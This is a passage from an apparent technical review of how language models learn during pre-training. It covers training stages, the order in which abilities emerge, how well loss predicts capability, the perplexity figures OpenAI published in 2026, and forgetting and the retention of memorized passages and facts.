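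A network can therefore change internally while its learning curve stays flat, and parts of it, such as the bigram subnetworks, can persist while the curve changes. Two checkpoints with the same surprisal may use entirely different procedures, or the same procedure carried out by different heads. Distinguishing these cases requires tests on the network's internal parts.

### Finding stages without choosing a behaviour first

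All these studies began with something the researchers already knew to look for. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried to find the stages of training first and interpret them afterwards. They tracked the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how tightly the weights are constrained. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty above.)

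Imagine moving the weights slightly away from their current values, and let V be the volume of the region where the loss rises by less than ε. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The region is then a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ = ½. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. A lower λ means the weights can change more without harming the predictions, so the solution is in a sense simpler.

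No one can calculate this volume directly for a real network. Hoogland and colleagues instead make random changes to the weights, keeping them near their current values and favouring low loss, and estimate λ from how much the average loss rises.

The reason for expecting stages comes from a theory of Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of the weights in the light of n examples. In a simplified form, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

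n · L + λ · ln n

where L is the solution's loss in nats. Suppose one solution has L = 2.0 and λ = 50, and a more complex one has L = 1.9 and λ = 100. The simpler solution wins until n reaches about 4,170, and then the complex one takes over. The preferred solution changes abruptly even though the examples arrive steadily. Training by gradient descent is a different process, so for language models this is an analogy and not a proof.

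Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only model with 3 million weights and estimated λ throughout training. They treated each plateau in the λ curve as a boundary between stages, which gave five stages. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach those of a bigram model |
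| 2 | 900–6,500 | The model learns common longer n-grams and starts using word position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | After 17,000 | None |

The first four stages match the progression from word pairs to longer sequences and the two-step construction of the induction circuit. Other seeds gave similar stages. The study found that the heads that later formed the circuit had begun to exchange information during stage 2, before any measured change in their attention or the model's predictions. The sudden improvement in stage 4 thus marks the completion of a mechanism that began to form thousands of steps earlier.

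The λ curve shows when something may have changed, but not what. To label the stages, Hoogland and colleagues still used tests designed around known mechanisms, and they found nothing significant in the fifth stage. They can't fully explain why λ fell during the third stage, when the two-part circuit was forming, and they do not claim to have shown that changes in λ cause changes in the network.

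*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) refined this method by calculating a separate coefficient for each attention head in the same kind of model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. By the end of training, induction heads had lower values than heads that had memorized many n-grams, which makes sense because copying follows one simple rule.

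*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) re-examined the model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied and measured how strongly each head responds to different kinds of token, much as Gordon and colleagues did to form their clusters. Principal component analysis of these responses picked out the known previous-token and induction heads, and another that attends to the current token. The researchers did not have to specify the circuit in advance, but they could check the result because they already knew most of the circuit from earlier work. Checking would be harder for an unknown mechanism.

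According to Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet (2026) then used such measurements to decide which tokens should count for more or less in training. In a model with 3 million weights, this could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit. No one has yet shown the same degree of control over a mechanism in a large model.

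## In what order do abilities appear, and does the average loss predict them?

Models of different sizes and families acquire simple abilities in a broadly similar order, starting with copying and ending with multi-step arithmetic. Among models trained on the same text in the same way, the average loss predicts abilities well. It predicts the abilities of finished AI systems less well, because developers add many abilities after pre-training.

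A token's learning curve shows how well a model predicts one word in one place. Translating from French or adding two numbers involves many tokens in many contexts, so researchers test such abilities separately. They ask each checkpoint the same questions and plot the share it answers correctly. A task's emergence time is the first checkpoint at which that share passes a set threshold, such as 80%.

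### Ninety-one small tasks

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* looks for a common order using 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task needs one operation, such as changing "run" to "running". A composite task, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING", chains two or three operations. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

The researchers tested Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints each. The tasks emerged in roughly this order:

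| Kind of task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Simple operations on letters | b (to a capital) | B |
| Finding facts and working out pronouns | Who got the apples that Alice gave to Bob? | Bob |
| Logic | If it rains, the ground gets wet. It rains. Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| World knowledge | Afghanistan (to its capital) | Kabul |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 | 14 |

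The groups overlap, and some tasks never emerged. Composites that involved spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero, probably because a model receives tokens and has to learn separately which letters they contain. Reasoning emerged late, which fits the finding that models learned individual tokens later in explicit reasoning than in ordinary web pages.

The study can place copying first but can't date it precisely, because induction heads can form well before the second checkpoint.

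### How well do the models agree?

For each pair of models, the researchers ranked the tasks by emergence time and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With a threshold of 80%, the correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

The paper's text lists only nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but its table of correlations includes a tenth, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, which brings the total to 45. Without that model, the mean correlation is 0.82, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

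Similar size seems to matter at least as much as a shared family. The 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model agrees more closely with a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model (0.92) than with the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model (0.72). Amber and Crystal correlate at 0.87 despite their different training data.

Part of this agreement may come from which tasks are hard, not from the order in which models learn the others. The researchers put every task that a model never learned into one group at the end of that model's ranking, so failing at the same tasks raises the correlation between two models. Suppose two models fail at the same 40 tasks out of 100 and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.77, because the 60 learned tasks rank ahead of the 40 failures in both models. Recalculating the correlations using only the tasks that both models learned would show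 how much of the 0.81 comes from a shared order.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement also depends on what counts as learning a task. A fixed threshold is the same for every model, while a relative threshold is a percentage of the best accuracy each model reaches on that task. The researchers compared several rules across the nine models named in the text.

| Rule for emergence | Mean rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
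|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Suppose one model eventually translates 95% of a list of words correctly and another never gets above 10%. With a relative threshold of 80%, the first has to reach 76% and the second only 8%. The second model could get an early emergence time for an ability it never really acquires. The researchers give this as the likely reason for the lower correlations. They suggest that a fixed threshold marks when the computation needed for a task starts to work, perhaps because the model has formed a circuit for it, though the accuracy curves alone can't confirm that.

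Another possible reason is that relative thresholds mostly remove the large group of failures at the end of the ranking, because any task on which a model makes some progress eventually passes. If that group produces much of the agreement under fixed thresholds, removing it should lower the correlations.

The results suggest that models reach a useful level of accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, but the order in which they make most of their own progress is much less consistent. The orders for the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion weights and the Pythia model with 1.4 billion correlate at 0.72 when the threshold is fixed at 50% accuracy, but at only 0.09 when it is relative to each model's own progress.

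Some of the tasks have only 10 questions, so their scores are noisy. A model that would get 70% right in the long run has a 15% chance of getting at least 9 out of 10 right at any one checkpoint. Over five checkpoints, it has a better than even chance of passing an 80% threshold at least once. Requiring the model to pass the threshold at three checkpoints in a row guards against this, and the mean correlation stayed at 0.79 with this rule.

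### Composite tasks and their parts

If models build complex abilities from simpler ones, a composite task should not emerge before any of its parts. This prediction held in 54 of the 76 cases the researchers examined (71%). In 19 cases, the composite emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 before both.

Some of these exceptions may come from how the tasks were designed. All three composites that appeared before both of their parts involved finding a first letter. In the paper's examples, the simple version of this task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, which may be easier. A model can also get some composites right without doing both steps. One task is to give the first letter of a Spanish word's English translation. For "hola" the answer is "h", from "hello", but "hola" also begins with "h", so a model that can't translate could still get it right.

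The 71% also includes ties, and a composite that never emerges can't count as early. Later emergence alone doesn't show that a composite depends on its parts.

### Predicting the curve of an untested task

The researchers also tried to predict a task's learning curve without testing the task during training. They represented each task by a function vector, the average internal activity of the model when it is about to give a correct answer. Tasks that a model solves in similar ways should have similar vectors.

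They left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracies of the other tasks, giving the most influence to tasks with similar vectors. The similarity between two tasks was

K = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

where d is the distance between their vectors and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. At a distance of 0 the similarity is 1, and at a distance of 2σ it is 0.14. A standard regression method then turned the similarities into weights.

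Across 26 composite tasks, the mean R² of the predictions was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. In one of the best cases, translating from French and writing the result in capitals, one model's predicted accuracy was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. For the same task from English into French, the error was 6.8 points and R² was 0.51.

R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures whether they have the same shape and ignores differences in height. When the researchers made the predictions from simple tasks alone, R² for the largest model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. Across all nine models, leaving out the other composites raised the error by 13.5 points on average. The simple tasks often indicated when a composite would improve, but not how good the model would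 become at it.

Most accuracy curves rise during training, so even a generic rising curve would have a fairly high R². Comparing the predictions with the average curve of the other tasks would show how much the function vectors contribute. The method also needs a model that can already solve some examples of the task, since the vectors come only from correct answers. It can therefore reconstruct how an existing ability developed, but not forecast one that no checkpoint has shown.

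### Grammar that gets worse before it gets better

An emergence time is meaningful only if accuracy mostly rises, but some grammatical abilities first get worse. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on Chinese grammar using pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, with only one sentence in each pair being acceptable. An English equivalent is "the books are new" and "the books is new". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher average log-probability per token. Averaging prevents a sentence from scoring lower merely because it is longer.

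The test has 118 types of sentence pair, grouped into 15 grammatical phenomena, with 300 pairs of each type. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-style models with 14 million to 1.4 billion weights on up to 3 billion tokens of Chinese books. They saved 46 checkpoints of each model trained on the full collection. In at least four phenomena, accuracy followed a U shape, falling at first and then recovering.

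Children's speech can follow a similar course. A child who has been saying "went" may learn the rule for regular past tenses, start saying "goed", and later learn the exception. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such dips in both children and language models to overgeneralization.

A dip can also arise because models learn local word patterns before sentence structure. An example is the Chinese pair meaning "Her little brother hates himself" and "Her little brother hates herself". In Chinese, "herself" begins with the same character as "her", so a model that has learned that words tend to recur may prefer the second sentence, which is wrong. To choose correctly, it has to link the pronoun to "brother".

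Suppose this local preference gives the wrong sentence an advantage of 2 bits, and the correct link, once learned, gives the right sentence an advantage of 3 bits. Early in training, the model has learned neither pattern and chooses at random. Then it learns the local pattern and tends to choose the wrong sentence. Finally it learns the link as well, and the right sentence has a net advantage of 1 bit. Accuracy over many such pairs would fall below 50% before rising above it. The dip comes from learning one useful pattern before another, not from forgetting.

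Scores below 50% suggest such a preference, since a model that knew nothing would get about half the pairs right. On the tests of words such as "himself", the finished Chinese models with 14 million, 160 million and 1.4 billion weights scored 43.6%, 39.9% and 56.4%. This shows that a somewhat better model can be worse at a particular ability, although the scores aren't a learning curve because they compare models of different sizes.

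If accuracy starts at 55%, falls to 40% and then climbs to 85%, a fixed threshold of 80% would give one late emergence time and would not show the earlier stage in which the model had learned the wrong preference. The average loss would not show that stage either, because it normally keeps falling while accuracy on these pairs gets worse.

### Does the same loss mean the same abilities?

Within a single run, the average loss is mostly a measure of training time, because it falls as training continues. Abilities that appear later therefore appear at lower losses. It is harder to determine whether two different models with the same loss have the same abilities.

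Two models with the same average loss need not have the same abilities. For example, if two skills each lower the loss by 0.1 bits, one model could learn only the first and another only the second, and their losses would be equal. But if all models learn skills in the same order, the loss shows how far along that order a model is. Evidence that loss predicts ability is therefore also indirect evidence for a shared order.

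In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2023) compared checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion weights. Larger models reach any given perplexity earlier in training, so the researchers matched checkpoints by perplexity instead of by number of steps. At the same perplexity, models of different sizes had improved most on similar sets of tokens. Perplexity also predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks well, regardless of model size.

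The comparison uses checkpoints from within the runs, so it is direct evidence about the order of learning. It suggests that a large model goes through much the same stages as a small one, but in fewer steps, and then continues further. In another test, models of all sizes at first gave increasing probability to grammatical sentences with false or nonsensical content, and only the larger models later lowered those probabilities.

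In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text to find the losses at which abilities appear. On some tests, including school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions, the models did no better than chance, whatever their size, until their loss fell below about 2.2, when accuracy began to rise. On other tests, accuracy was already improving steadily at higher losses.

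These thresholds hold only for a fixed body of text, tokenizer and model design. A loss of 2.2 on another text could correspond to a much better or worse model. Even with all three fixed, a threshold shows only that the ability appears by the time the average loss reaches a certain level. Most of that average comes from tokens that have nothing to do with mathematics, so the threshold doesn't identify what the model had to learn.

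### Can the scoring create a sudden jump?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Their examples compare models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints from a single training run.

Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

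| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all five right | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 77% |

If a five-token answer counts only when every token is correct, and errors are independent, raising the accuracy on each token from 50% to 60% adds only about 5 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds about 26. The score therefore stays low for a long time and then rises quickly, even though the model improves steadily. A measure that gives partial credit, such as the average number of correct tokens, would show the steady improvement.

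Du and colleagues reply that their thresholds remain with continuous scores, such as the probability of the correct option. This shows that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't cause every jump. But a multiple-choice test also requires a model to match an answer to its letter. A model might learn the facts gradually and only later learn to pick the right letter, in which case even a continuous score would jump late.

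Surprisal is already a continuous measure, so the objection doesn't undermine the steps in single-token curves. But it does affect the order of the 91 tasks, where only an exact answer counts. To pass an 80% threshold, a model must assign 80% probability to a one-token answer, but about 96% to each token of a five-token answer. Tasks with long answers will therefore tend to emerge later, even if the model improves at the same rate on every token.

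Composite tasks have the same disadvantage. If a model changes the form of a word and capitalizes correctly 85% of the time each, it will do both correctly only 72% of the time, assuming independent errors. The composite is then still below the 80% threshold that both parts have passed, although the model may have nothing further to learn about combining them. The scoring therefore causes some of the delay between parts and composites.

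### What do OpenAI's figures add?

In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexities that link average loss to much more advanced abilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

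Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the chart uses natural logarithms, so the values are in nats. These values correspond to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37% on the correct next token for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. A value of 0.70 would correspond to 50%. The text is OpenAI's own code, which is probably more predictable than ordinary prose, so these figures can't be compared with the threshold of 2.2.

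The differences look small, but how much they matter depends on the entropy floor, which nobody knows. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the loss above the floor if the floor for this code is 0.50, and 55% if it is 0.65. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties with the measure, including the unknown floor.

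The loss at which an ability will appear is also hard to predict. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would correspond to which values on the chart. It is much easier to match a past breakthrough to a loss of 0.76 than to predict which ability will appear at 0.70.

METR's analysis, by Cotra and Denain with Cunningham, dates the bend in OpenAI's chart to February 2026, after which the loss fell much faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simple explanation, that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The faster fall would then be a burst of catching up and might not last. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but argues that METR should have included it as the default explanation.

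The bend could also be partly due to the measurements. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the chart may not correct for this, and that the held-out text is small, though he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. The training data changed as well, and a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better whether or not it has improved at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that better data had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Because the training data differed, they compared their models on benchmarks instead of by loss on one fixed text.

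The chart compares separate models, and the mathematical results came from systems that had received further training, so the figures don't show whether a single run would acquire the same abilities as its loss passed 0.91, 0.80 and 0.76. To find out, researchers would have to take checkpoints from one run at those losses, give each the same further training and test them all on the same problems.

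### How much can abilities improve at the same loss?

After pre-training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behaviour that succeeds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that the pre-training loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pre-training, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki adds in a post that reasoning step by step before answering doesn't lower perplexity either, although it can help a model solve problems.

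Finished systems with similar pre-training loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came after pre-training.

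Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for models whose weights anyone can download. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each base model, the version before any later training, and took the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. He then fitted

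score ≈ constant − b · (log-perplexity) + c · (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (35% to 75%). The formula fitted the scores closely (R² = 0.90), so perplexity and release date together predict ability well in this group.

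Ivanov dealt with two problems that complicate OpenAI's chart. He adjusted the perplexities for differences between tokenizers, and he measured them on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference to the result, which is some evidence that a measure based only on code need not be misleading.

The 6.9 points can't be attributed to any one change, because the release date stands in for everything that changed over time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better training data. Two base models with the same perplexity may also differ in what they have learned. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, particularly if developers agreed to limit perplexity and put all their effort into other improvements.

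A developer could deliberately build a model whose average loss is a poor measure of its ability. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter. The surprisal of an event with zero probability is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make the model's average loss infinite.

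## Why do some predictions get worse again, and how are facts kept?

Some predictions get worse because the model has become more accurate overall, and others because later training has overwritten something useful. Researchers call both of these "forgetting", and they apply the word to three different measurements:

- **A rise in surprisal on unseen text.** The model never trained on the passage, so it has no memory of it to lose. Its general way of predicting has changed.
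- **Loss of a memorized training passage.** The model could once continue a passage from its training text word for word, and no longer can.
- **Loss of a fact.** The model could once give a country's capital, however the question was worded, and no longer can.

Forgettability, the sum of a curve's rises, measures only the first of these when the test text is held out. The three also don't always occur together, since a model may lose the exact wording of a passage but keep the fact it contained.

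### How a better model can predict a token worse

The "lane" in "fastlane" is an example of the first kind. In a test passage advertising a tool for building apps, "lane" is the next token after "fastlane handles tedious tasks so fast", although "so fast" reads like the end of a sentence. The surprisal of "lane" has similar peaks and dips in all five runs by Chang and colleagues.

Most tokens have similar learning curves across runs. The median token's curve in one run is closer to its own curve in a second run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. A rise that recurs in all five runs can't come from one unlucky batch, because each run trains on the text in a different order.

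The model may be learning conflicting clues at different times, as in the Chinese grammar tests, though the curve alone can't confirm this. The name "fastlane" opens the same sentence, so copying from earlier text favours "lane", but knowing how sentences end favours a full stop.

Chang and colleagues point out that such a rise doesn't necessarily mean the model has become worse. Suppose that in contexts like this one, a full stop comes next 99% of the time and "lane" 1%.

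| | Probability of "lane" | Surprisal of "lane" | Average loss in such contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 5% | 4.3 bits | 0.117 bits |
| Later checkpoint | 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.081 bits |

The later checkpoint has the correct probabilities and a lower average loss, even though the surprisal of this occurrence of "lane" rises by 2.3 bits.

### How many tokens get worse?

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) sorted tokens by whether their loss was high or low at the start and end of a training run. They saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens of training and measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens.

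| Loss at the start | Loss at the end | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 51% |
| High | Low | 26% |
| Low | High | 12% |
| High | High | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens improved markedly, and about one in eight got worse. Many tokens in the two unchanged groups also fluctuated throughout.

These shares come from further training of an existing model, not from pre-training from scratch. Lin and colleagues started with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, and trained it on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The model had presumably learned most of the low-loss tokens before then. Some of the 12% may also have got worse because the training text changed from general to mathematical.

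Lin and colleagues then tried to spend training only on tokens that the model could usefully learn. They first trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. For each token in the main training text, they calculated

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

and trained on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss. A token with losses of 6 and 5.8 has an excess of only 0.2, so it probably drops out as unpredictable. A token with losses of 4 and 1 has an excess of 3 and stays in. Tokens that both models predict well drop out too. The model still reads every token as context.

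Average accuracy on nine math tests rose to 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text. For a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 70% of the tokens, average accuracy rose from 55.8% to 66.2%.

The reference model probably accounts for part of this gain. Its training text included synthetic problems and solutions from GPT models, so selecting tokens with it favours similar text. When Lin and colleagues didn't use such high-quality text, the average improvement was at most 3.3%. The experiment shows that choosing tokens can help, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of leaving out tokens whose predictions get worse or never improve.

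### When gains on one token cancel gains on another

Two ordinary tokens can conflict during training. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski give the example of a colon, which often comes before either "the" or a new line. Until the model can tell the two situations apart, a training step that improves its predictions in one worsens them in the other, as with the appositions and lists found using POLCA.

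Most of Rosenfeld and Risteski's experiments used images. A blue sky suggests an aeroplane, but birds also appear against one. The network first settles on a compromise between the two groups. As it becomes more sensitive to the sky, each training step overshoots the compromise. The loss on planes jumps while the loss on other sky pictures falls, and the next step reverses this. These swings grow until the average loss spikes. The researchers saw the same pattern in transformers trained on text. It could explain why a token's surprisal fluctuates from step to step, but a rise that lasts for much of a run needs another cause, such as the conflicting clues in the "fastlane" passage.

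Conflicts between tokens may also affect the average loss. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained six models with 14 million to 472 million weights. With both axes logarithmic, each loss curve consists of two nearly straight parts with a bend at around step 5,000 or 6,000. After the bend,

L(T) ≈ L_d · (t_d / T)^r

where t_d and L_d are the step and loss at the bend, and r is the slope afterwards. The slope is 0.013 for the smallest model and 0.035 for the largest, so doubling the number of steps lowers their losses by 0.9% and 2.4%.

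Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which the model can improve on some tokens only by getting worse on others. They measure how much the changes in token losses cancel:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

where Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss on token i between two checkpoints. D is 0 if all tokens move in the same direction and 1 if the gains and losses cancel exactly. The next table follows two invented tokens through three intervals.

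| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token A (bits) | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| Change in token B (bits) | −0.50 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Mean size of the changes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Fall in the average loss | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The tokens change as much in every interval, but the average improves 25 times more slowly in the third than in the first. In general, the change in the average equals the mean size of the changes multiplied by (1 − D).

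In the real models, the mean size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5 around the bend, which slows progress by a factor of 1.5, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slows it by a factor of 10. At a D of 0.95, the model loses about 0.9 bits on some tokens for every bit it gains on others, so a smoothly falling average at this stage reflects only the small difference between much larger gains and losses.

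It is less clear that conflict causes the slowdown. The gradients of different tokens must cancel wherever the average loss stops improving, whatever the reason. Even a perfect predictor of coin tosses has opposing gradients, because each "heads" pushes the predicted probability of heads up and each "tails" pushes it down. This opposition reflects the entropy floor, and no training method could remove it.

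But the bend comes well before that point. The six models reached it at losses of 3.1 to 4.1 nats, while a 7-billion-weight OLMo model in the same comparison ended at 2.0. Some of the conflict must therefore involve distinctions that a bigger model can learn. Larger models also had less cancellation after the bend and slowed down less, as expected from the explanation. A direct test would be to reduce the conflict at a fixed model size and see whether the loss falls faster. Mircea and colleagues suggest this as a way to improve training but have not yet done it.

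### How models keep or lose training passages

Early work on forgetting tracked how well models remembered passages after training on them. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models once on a special batch of text, then resumed ordinary training. Accuracy on the special batch fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and approached a lower limit, which they called the forgetting baseline. Larger models had higher baselines, so the researchers concluded that larger models forget less. Training on the batch several times in succession raised the baseline slightly, but spacing out the repetitions made hardly any difference.

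The baseline probably overstates how much the models remembered. Tirumala and colleagues counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction, but a model also predicts many tokens correctly in passages it was not trained on, and larger models predict more of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) later tracked an OLMo 2 model's loss on individual batches. The loss was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on a batch, because the training algorithm carries part of each gradient over into later updates. The loss then rose gradually to the level of a model that had not trained on the batch.

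Yet finished models can recite some passages exactly, including a few that occur only once or twice in the training text. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied how Pythia models come to do this. They counted a passage as memorized if the finished model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They compared memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training text with memorized passages that occur five times or fewer, and with unmemorized control passages from both frequency groups.

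The model with a billion weights began memorizing early. Its loss on frequent memorized passages separated from its loss on the controls by step 256 of 143,000, and its loss on rare memorized passages did so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, its top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, nearly twice the share in the controls. Its accuracy on the grammar test BLiMP first levelled off at about the same time, so the model was memorizing text while it was still learning basic grammar.

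To find out why some passages last, Eichin and colleagues split each change in a passage's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the update and the direction that most reduces the loss on the passage, so a negative value means the update increases that loss.

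When the model trained on a passage itself, the alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized passages, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones and 0.18 for the controls. From step 256 onwards, training on other text had a negative alignment with the frequent memorized passages, so it kept weakening the model's memory of them. Its alignment with the rare ones was close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a model needs many repetitions to keep the frequent passages, whereas it keeps the rare ones because other training mostly doesn't affect them.

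A lack of interference can't fully account for the memorized rare passages, because other training had just as little effect on the rare controls. The model gained more from training on the memorized passages. These estimates are approximate, because Eichin and colleagues used only 32 passages per group and inserted them into simulated updates instead of tracing when they had actually appeared in training. Their results support Tirumala and colleagues' claim that larger models forget less, but contradict the claim that they memorize faster.

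### What happens each time a model reads a fact

To follow a fact from its first appearance, researchers need one that the model can't already know. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied "fastlane", did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* with 120 invented passages, including one about the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. They resumed ordinary pre-training from OLMo checkpoints with 1 and 7 billion weights, but replaced a small part of some batches with these passages.

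Some models received the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. Others received ten paraphrases of it, and a third group received the passage only once. After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a key phrase in three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and one that required combining several statements.

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then declined until the next. Each decline erased only part of the gain, so the log-probability rose over repeated exposures. The gain was largest for the copied sentences and smallest for the combined statements, but it faded more slowly for the combined statements.

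Identical copies produced bigger initial gains than paraphrases, even on the reworded sentences, but those gains faded faster. By step 2,000, the gains from both were similar. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models improve when developers remove duplicates from the training text.

The 7-billion-weight model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but checkpoints trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than those trained on 170 billion. Frank similarly found that each exposure to a word had about the same effect throughout training. A longer run therefore seems to teach a model more facts because it includes more exposures to them, not because the model gets better at learning them.

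### Can a fact be too rare to learn?

Let R(t) be the share of the gain that remains t steps after the last peak. The researchers found that it falls roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

Suppose a model has 80% of its gain from seeing a fact left after 10 steps and loses another 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in time. It has 60% left after 100 steps, 40% after 1,000 and nothing after 100,000. If the fact comes up only every 200,000 steps, the model starts from nothing each time and never learns it. Chang, Park and colleagues call the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact the learnability threshold, and propose it as a reason models know so little about obscure subjects.

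The threshold depends on extending the line far beyond the measurements. The paper describes the decline as a power law, but a true power law approaches zero without reaching it. If the decline did the same, a little of each gain would always remain, and even very rare facts could accumulate. Researchers would have to follow the invented facts for much longer to tell whether the decline reaches zero or only approaches it.

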